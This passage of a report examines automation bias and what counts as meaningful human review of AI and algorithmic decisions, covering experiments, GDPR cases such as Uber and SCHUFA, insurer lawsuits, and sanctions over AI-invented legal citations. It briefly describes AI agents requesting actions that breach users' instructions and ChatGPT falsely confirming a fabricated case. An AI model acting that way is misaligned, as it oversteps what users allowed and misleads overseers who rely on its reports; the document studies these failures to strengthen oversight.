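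### Cadets, doctors and caseworkers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for civilians of similar age and education.

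The civilians came from an older survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, though changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

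The cadets' better result may not be due to military training. They had volunteered for the study, took the test three years after the civilians, and had done much better in the practice rounds, although the estimate adjusts for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure looks inflated. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which should give about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592. Their count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, which would wrongly treat keeping that answer as rejecting advice.

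Wrong advice sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

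Later medical studies found a similar effect, though not always of the same size. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from public administration. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, some child-protection workers could see an algorithm's predictions when deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm. The trial measured children's welfare, which matters more than agreement with a score, but it doesn't give the share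 of wrong predictions that workers caught.

In one study covered by the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while other studies found frequent overrides. The 30% override rate shows that judges used their discretion, but not that they overrode the right recommendations.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions. Combining them tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

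An approver who lowers an accurate system's overall accuracy by rejecting some real targets may still be worth keeping if they also catch many false positives. Accuracy usually counts every error equally, but a missed fighter and a dead civilian are not equivalent under the law of war.

### Why people miss errors, and which remedies work

An approver can anchor on a label such as "barracks", just as a commander can on an early casualty estimate. To reduce reliance on wrong AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested having people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs worked better than explanations, but they didn't eliminate the reliance, and participants liked them less. The X-ray readers also formed an opinion first, and wrong advice still made them less accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the human and AI judgements independently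 and combining them afterwards.

It is harder for reviewers to decide before learning the system's answer when the system also selects the cases. If reviewers see a man's file only because the software flagged him, they already know how the system classified him. An army could mix in files that the system hadn't flagged and hide the scores until the reviewer had classified each one. Reviews would take longer, but the reviewer could no longer assume that the answer was "fighter".

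**Rarity.** People who seldom find an error stop expecting one. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching simulated luggage for tools missed 7% of them when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Planted errors are meant to counter this. *Looks Fine to Me* provides a rough test, because some of the agent's code failed visibly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an occasional planted error may keep people alert only briefly. Wolfe's group later had more success with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right.

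Planted errors may be more useful for measurement. They let an organisation find out what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it could otherwise know only if it later learned the truth about each case. The organisation must make sure that nobody can act on a planted error, as in the Claude Code experiment, where approving the dangerous command didn't run it.

People check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction required extra work. The falling detection rate in long Claude Code sessions fits this pattern, though boredom and rarity could also explain it.

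Giving reviewers more time may help, but the evidence is indirect. Programmers who resolved a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code. Reducing the number of requests also isn't enough by itself. In Yan's study, the rule-writers received 40% fewer requests than those who decided on everything, and they still blocked less overreach.

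Fear of blame may make approvers reluctant to reject a recommendation. If they reject it and turn out to be wrong, they have only their own judgement to point to, whereas if they accept a wrong recommendation, they can point to the system. The fear has some basis, since mock jurors in a 2025 study were more likely to find a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. There is better experimental evidence on how outsiders assign blame than on how fear of blame changes approvals.

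The remedy with some experimental support is to hold reviewers accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors when they were accountable for either one. Staff learn to approve recommendations if their office questions every rejection but never an approval.

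Reviewers can also lose the ability to do the task without AI. A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy centres found that doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before they had begun using it to spot growths, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop. Regular practice without the system is the natural remedy, but there is still little evidence that it prevents the loss.

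Subject knowledge helps reviewers more than experience with AI tools. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A short course on AI isn't a reliable substitute either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training. Those who received flawed ChatGPT advice scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice.

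Feedback on accuracy seems to help reviewers catch more errors. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice with the task may explain part of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed. Armies often don't learn whom they killed, so they can seldom give such feedback.

### When an explanation helps

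*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If a program draws its route through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But if a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists age and past arrests as the main factors, the list may describe the model accurately, and the reader still can't tell whether the prediction is right.

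*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the others received an AI diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate group, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI.

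However, the model's reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists spot errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning and about 31% with hardly any explanation, though some may have reached it by themselves. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. The reasoning still showed a benefit after one statistical adjustment for this, but no significant benefit among cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

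The ranked list did worst when the model was wrong. Radiologists gave the model's incorrect top diagnosis as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time, even though doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. A list of five plausible diagnoses may look thorough but give the reader no way to choose between them.

Explanations that point to evidence have done better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless by themselves. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks for permission to send it to the auditor, an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, on one of four screens.

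| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

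Most of the improvement came from giving people facts they could compare with the user's instructions, as Fok and Weld would predict. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain, since the estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, they approved seven of 30 with either the log or the organised version.

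Fok and Weld's condition therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could run and test the code as much as they liked, but most still missed the defects. A poor explanation can also do harm. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

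### How closely the experiments resemble real approvals

Some experiments probably overstate people's automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

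Other features of the experiments make reviewing easier than it is in real life. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, and almost a third of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. A good decision-support system makes fewer errors, so people expect them less. The dangerous command in the Claude Code experiment was also meant to be obvious, whereas a targeting system's wrong flags usually look plausible. No laboratory reproduces months of night shifts or an enemy trying to deceive the system.

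None of these experiments studied officers approving real strikes, and the closest one used cadets and pictures of aircraft, so we can't assume that a targeting officer would catch 13.6% of errors, or 90%. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Wrong advice misled some people in every group tested with it, including experienced specialists.

### What a legal duty can fairly demand

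The law can fairly require an approver to carry out specific checks that have a visible result, such as looking up the date of an image, comparing a building with a newer picture, asking where a second source got its information, or recording a classification before seeing the score. Most people can do this if they have the access and a few minutes. An approver can also refuse approval when the evidence is missing. Skipping one of these checks is a personal failure, and statistics about automation bias don't excuse it.

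It is much less fair to expect an approver to stay alert through hundreds of nearly identical requests, ignore a recommendation they have already seen, or reconstruct hidden steps from a one-line summary. A rule to "remain vigilant" requires all of this without giving approvers anything specific to do, and it mainly helps the organisation blame them if they miss an error.

The duty to verify binds the state as well as the approver, so standards don't have to fall to whatever tired people can manage. The state can limit how many recommendations each person reviews, show reviewers the evidence, and measure how many planted errors they catch. If they catch only one in seven, the state can't treat their approval as verification and must find another way to check the target.

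## When human review counts as meaningful in civil law

Companies and public offices in Europe sometimes have to show a court that a human reviewer did more than click to approve a decision. This is because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects for a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as losing a job does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then protect the person in other ways.

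The word "solely" leaves a loophole in the rule. A bank could pay someone to press "confirm" after every automated refusal and then claim that a human had decided. Regulators therefore had to define what counts as a real check.

### The regulators' test

Europe's data-protection authorities defined meaningful human review in guidelines last revised in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes the main passage. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement", and someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result doesn't count as a human decision-maker. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

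Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, said in 2019 that reviewers must weigh and interpret the recommendation and consider other factors. It also warned that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

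Authority is the easiest part of the test to fake. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members could not have corrected any errors they found.

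"All the relevant data" should also include information that isn't in the system. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a civil servant who once assessed a family's finances by talking to them at home. If an online form replaces the visit, a reviewer can study every field and still miss whatever the form doesn't cover.

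The 2018 test doesn't include time, although reviewers need it to consider all the relevant data. In 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that time constraints on staff can affect the outcome. A fuller definition of meaningful human review would be review by someone who has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome and who uses them, though their use is the hardest condition to prove.

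### Uber's two reviewers in Krakow

Four drivers who lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said its software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of its risk team then examined the case, and Uber said internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond those the software had supplied.

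Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that there had been meaningful human intervention. On paper, the procedure was better than much of the human review that armies reportedly carry out.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the case. The employees worked remotely in Krakow, and Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these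 three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and based its decision on that conversation.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

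An interview can be an independent check. If the software flags a driver for taking long detours to raise the fare, he may be able to show that the road was closed, which the two employees might not have learned by discussing the flag with each other. But holding an interview doesn't prove that anyone listened, and a company could try to satisfy the ruling with a two-minute call before every dismissal.

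The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the Krakow team thought about the software's flags before approving them, much as the Dutch state couldn't explain why it had bombed the compound in Chora. It didn't find that the team had approved the flags without thinking. The employees may have worked carefully, but Uber had kept or produced too little evidence to prove it.

On the same day, the court ruled in a case involving Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that had refused to explain its "fraud probability scores" and other profiles. According to WageIndicator's summary, the court ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision.

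*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises a side effect of these rulings, which is that a company could escape its duty to explain a decision by introducing a real reviewer. The court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. If a person makes the final decision with an algorithm's help, the driver may have no right under the GDPR to learn how the algorithm worked, even if it strongly influenced the decision. The EU's AI Act later filled part of this gap by adding a separate right to an explanation for decisions based on some high-risk systems.

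In October 2023 a judge found that Uber owed two drivers €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, for failing to obey the appeal ruling. The judge wanted to know about the software, but according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union, Uber had responded to the order only with more information about its human review.

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed a much larger fine of €824,990,000 on Uber. Uber's systems had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers because of low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, reports that the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber denies automating permanent removals and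 considers the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed.

The fine is a strong warning against having no reviewer, but it gives little guidance on how good a reviewer must be. It is much easier for a regulator to show that there was no review than that a review was poor.

### When the score is already the decision

A system can also determine the outcome before the case reaches the reviewer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. A woman whom the courts call OQ was refused credit after SCHUFA had sent a lender negative information about her. She asked how the agency had calculated her score, but SCHUFA wouldn't reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

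In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court had reported that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' main concern, which was that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the credit agency's work would count as mere preparation and the bank making the decision would not know how the score worked.

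In Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch Senate document, the government accepts that Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human takes the final decision. Approvers could find the SCHUFA ruling more demanding than the one on Uber. The regulators' guidelines focus on what the reviewer did, whereas the test in SCHUFA is how far the outcome depends on the score.

Suppose two clerks each follow a credit score in 98 of 100 cases (an invented example). The first reads the applicant's payslips, calls the employer when something looks odd, and agrees so often because the score is reliable. The second looks only at the score. A rule based only on how often outcomes follow scores would treat both clerks the same, although only the first would notice that the credit agency had mixed up two people with the same name.

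The Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a letter to the Dutch tax authority, that a decision is no longer fully automated if there is a meaningful manual check between the software's selection and any serious consequence. That seems the better reading, since a careful reviewer shouldn't have to overrule good recommendations just to prove their independence. Applying it requires someone to find out what the reviewer actually does.

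The tax authority was using more than 100 tools to select people or tax returns for extra attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of them and none for nearly 15%, and it didn't know about the rest. The regulator replied that the authority still had to assess whether the reported involvement was meaningful. An outsider can learn little about a review from "human involved" on an inventory or "approved" on a target list.

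Later cases have mostly concerned credit scoring and the right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU court held that an Austrian customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a credit check had used her data, after a phone company refused her a contract worth about €10 a month. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three more cases. Austria's regulator found certain automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025, and a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores in November 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

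### Rules that describe the reviewer's task

Article 22 doesn't specify what a reviewer must do, so courts and regulators have had to work it out. Newer rules are somewhat more explicit, though several duties did not yet apply in December 2026.

| Rule | What it says about the reviewer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Nothing directly. The guidelines require authority, competence and consideration of all relevant data | In force. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025 |
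| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision is solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement" | The rules on automated decisions have applied since 5 February 2026 |
| California's regulations on automated decision-making | The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and be able to change the decision | In force since January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions |
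| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The overseer must be able to understand, interpret, disregard and stop a high-risk system | EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring |

The British act writes the word "meaningful" into law but largely leaves its definition to guidance and later regulations. It does require organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling. Whether review is meaningful also matters less under the act, because British organisations may now make many significant decisions entirely by machine, provided they inform the person, let the person respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The stricter rule now applies mainly to sensitive information such as health data. If human review is too weak to count as meaningful, a British employer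 may therefore owe applicants only these safeguards, whereas a French employer may have broken a prohibition.

The proposed EU rewrite would move in a similar direction. According to PPC Land's summary, it would allow a company to rely on automation alone even where a human could have made the decision.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says that when employers use recruitment software, meaningful involvement must extend to every candidate. Some employers let a program rank applicants and then have a manager look at only the best ones. If the manager studies the top 20 of 500 applications, the software alone has rejected the other 480. Having managers and psychologists help design the scoring isn't enough either, because they do so long before anyone applies and can't change a particular result.

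California's rules give the most practical description of meaningful review. They apply to businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to act on that analysis. The words "any other information" would exclude a reviewer who sees only the score. They don't require the reviewer to look for new information, so a caseworker could satisfy them by rereading the file the software used.

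Article 14 of the AI Act mostly covers how companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Another article requires users to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law firm DLA Piper notes that some users must also describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 14 also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but this gives them nothing specific to check.

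The same article contains a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a false match does the most harm.

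Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of errors, as the testers in the Claude Code experiment did, would together catch about 25% if their misses were unrelated. The gain will probably be smaller if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the match, or if both compare the same blurred photographs. Uber's procedure also required two people to agree, but this did not persuade the Amsterdam judges that the review was meaningful.

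### A medical review in 1.2 seconds

The clearest dispute about review time involves American health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the program passed the claim to a doctor, who could sign a batch of refusals without opening a patient's file.

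At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna could have reduced that time by sending doctors fewer claims, for instance by paying the cheapest ones without review.

The average also doesn't show how the time was distributed. A doctor who opened one file in 100 for two minutes and signed the rest unseen would average 1.2 seconds per file. So doctors may have read some files, but they could not have read most of them.

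Cigna says the report misrepresented PxDx, which it describes as a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI. The company says the tool helps it pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap tests, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. Cigna has a point when a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, since a doctor could read the file for an hour without finding a reason to pay. But medical necessity usually depends on the patient, and a code can't show that a woman had an unusual scan because her mother died of ovarian cancer.

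Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the patients alleged that Cigna broke those terms by leaving the decision to an algorithm. In March 2025 the judge found this claim plausible and let part of the case proceed, but did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had worked as ProPublica described.

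In 2023, families in Minnesota sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over its use of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. The families allege that the company cut off payment for older patients recovering in nursing homes based on these estimates, overruling the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict only guides care planning, and that medical directors decide coverage under the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

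In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed the two based on the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealth had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. That ruling also left the facts to be decided later.

The families say that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those patients may have had the strongest cases, so a smaller share of all refusals may have been wrong. With so few appeals, an insurer has little reason to find out how many of the other refusals were mistaken.

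Both lawsuits survived largely because the insurers had promised a human decision. An insurer could respond by assigning more doctors or by deleting the promise. Deleting it would not free many California health plans from human review, because a state law that took effect in January 2025 allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

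Time per case is much better evidence against a review than for one, since a doctor may spend that time re-reading the codes that produced the refusal. A company that expects a lawsuit can also easily tell its staff to leave each file open for longer.

### Courts that assume the official looked

Canadian courts presume that an official has considered all the evidence in a file unless the applicant shows otherwise, which is almost the opposite of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's starting position. Immigration lawyers have tested this presumption in cases involving Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays information from many visa applications together and helps officers draft their notes.

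In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur who had been refused a work permit argued that the Chinook software had made the decision. The Federal Court relied on evidence that a visa officer had made it. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the immigration department says Chinook contains no AI. The judge considered the use of AI irrelevant because a court should ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record, not which tools helped produce it.

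This approach has the advantage that a court can overturn an unreasonable refusal even if a conscientious officer spent all day on it, and the court doesn't have to investigate an official's working habits in every case. Canada handles millions of applications a year, and requiring officers to prove that they had read each page would leave them less time to review applications.

Reasons can look adequate even when nobody has thought about them. If software offers a standard paragraph saying that the applicant has weak ties to their home country, an officer can paste it into a file that contains evidence of a house, a job and three children there. Canada's Federal Court partly addressed this problem in *Cepeda-Gutierrez* (1998). It held that the more important the contrary evidence an official fails to mention, the more readily a court may infer that the official ignored it. This gives officers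 who know the rule a good reason to look for evidence that contradicts the standard paragraph.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin trusted the reviewer in a different way. Eric Loomis had admitted fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The program's maker treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could examine it.

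The court allowed judges to use such scores if the score doesn't determine the sentence. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest the program overstates the risk posed by minority defendants. Loomis lost because the trial judge had given other reasons and said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

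The warnings are sensible, but they leave a judge unsure what to do, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know whether this score is too high, or by how much. A judge's assurance that the score made no difference is also weak evidence, since people who have seen a number can't easily tell what they would have thought without it. The claim would be much easier to believe if the judge had recorded a provisional sentence before opening the report.

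### Which approach gives approvers a reason to check?

If courts presume that a review took place, they treat an official who reads every file the same as one who reads none until somebody brings a case and finds a flaw in the reasons. Few people bring a case. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal one type of refusal. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 people and 5% of them appeal. Even if all of those appeals succeed, the office corrects only five of its 100 mistakes.

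Requiring the organisation to prove that its review was meaningful also has drawbacks. Companies may produce records instead of carrying out checks, and Uber described its procedures at length when a judge had asked about something else. A small charity or an understaffed benefits office could also lose a case over a careful decision because it kept poor notes.

Even so, the burden of proof seems to create better incentives, partly because it influences the approver through the employer. Most of these rules bind organisations, so the caseworker who clicks "refuse" won't normally pay the fine. But an employer that may have to explain its reviewers' work has a reason to hire qualified people and give them time. It also has a reason to value well-founded rejections of AI recommendations, because a court might ask for cases in which the reviewer changed the outcome, as the Amsterdam judges in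 effect did.

A court can't establish that review was meaningful just by counting rejections, because a company could tell its staff to overturn 3% of recommendations at random. It would learn more by asking what information the reviewer had that the software lacked, and what happened when that information conflicted with the recommendation. The Canadian inference from unmentioned evidence suits this approach because it makes ignoring contrary facts risky without penalizing reviewers who agree with good recommendations.

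None of the four rules in the table requires an organisation to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. Uber could have added invented fraud cases to the Krakow team's work, with innocent explanations in the file, and counted how many the team cleared. A good result would have been better evidence of a real review than Uber's protocols were, and Uber would have learned of a bad result before it dismissed anyone.

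## What lawyers, police and doctors must check for themselves

The rules on meaningful review mostly bind organisations, but lawyers, police officers and doctors also answer personally for what they approve. That now includes AI output, such as a draft full of citations, a face match or a finding on a scan. A lawyer can check a citation in minutes. A detective has to find other evidence for a face match, because studying the match can't verify it. A radiologist often can check an image-reading program only by reading the image themselves.

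### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a civil filing in a US federal trial court certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The test is objective, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a false citation was real can still have broken the rule.

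Long before lawyers used AI, the Supreme Court upheld a Rule 11 penalty against a publisher that sued without making a quick check it could have done by telephone (*Business Guides v. Chromatic*, 1991). The publisher had planted false entries in its trade directories to catch copiers, and accused a competitor of copying ten of them. The trial judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten entries contained no false information.

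The first prominent American case about AI-invented citations was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. The passenger's brief cited seven cases that didn't exist, according to Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge as a member of the court, but its citation led to a different case. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. This wasn't an independent check, because ChatGPT had supplied the case. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

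The leading English decision, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with two cases together. In the first, a very junior barrister instructed by a law centre had cited five fictitious cases. The solicitors called these "minor citation errors", and the judge who first dealt with the matter was scathing about the phrase, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). He couldn't establish that AI had invented the cases, but he still made the legal team pay costs and referred them to their regulators. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist.

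The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It started no contempt proceedings, but it told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone there understands this duty. It said courts would ask in future whether they had done so (New Law Journal, *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases*, 2025).

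### Three checks for every citation

A lawyer must verify that each cited authority exists, says what the filing claims, and is still good law. The times below are rough estimates and don't come from any court.

| What to check | How to check it | An error this would catch | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Look up the citation in a legal database | *Varghese*, whose citation led to another case | 1 minute |
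| It says what the filing claims | Search for the quoted words, then read enough to learn what the court decided | A real case with an invented quotation | 5 to 20 minutes |
| It is still good law | Run a citator, a tool that lists later decisions affecting the case | A judgment that a higher court has since reversed | 1 to 5 minutes |

The second check matters more than it did in 2023. Elrod, the chief judge of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than fake cases. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, partly because she had been evasive about using AI. (Her brief was defending a colleague whom a trial judge had penalised for not investigating a client's claims.)

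In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), every authority cited in the brief was real, but the brief misstated how one case ended. The lawyer, Steven Howe, represented a man who got a longer sentence because the trial judge considered him a leader in drug dealing. Howe had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief claimed that the appeals court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, but the court had upheld it. Anyone who only looked up the case name would have missed the error. The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline. It also held that he couldn't leave the checking to his staff or skip it because the tool came from a trusted legal publisher.

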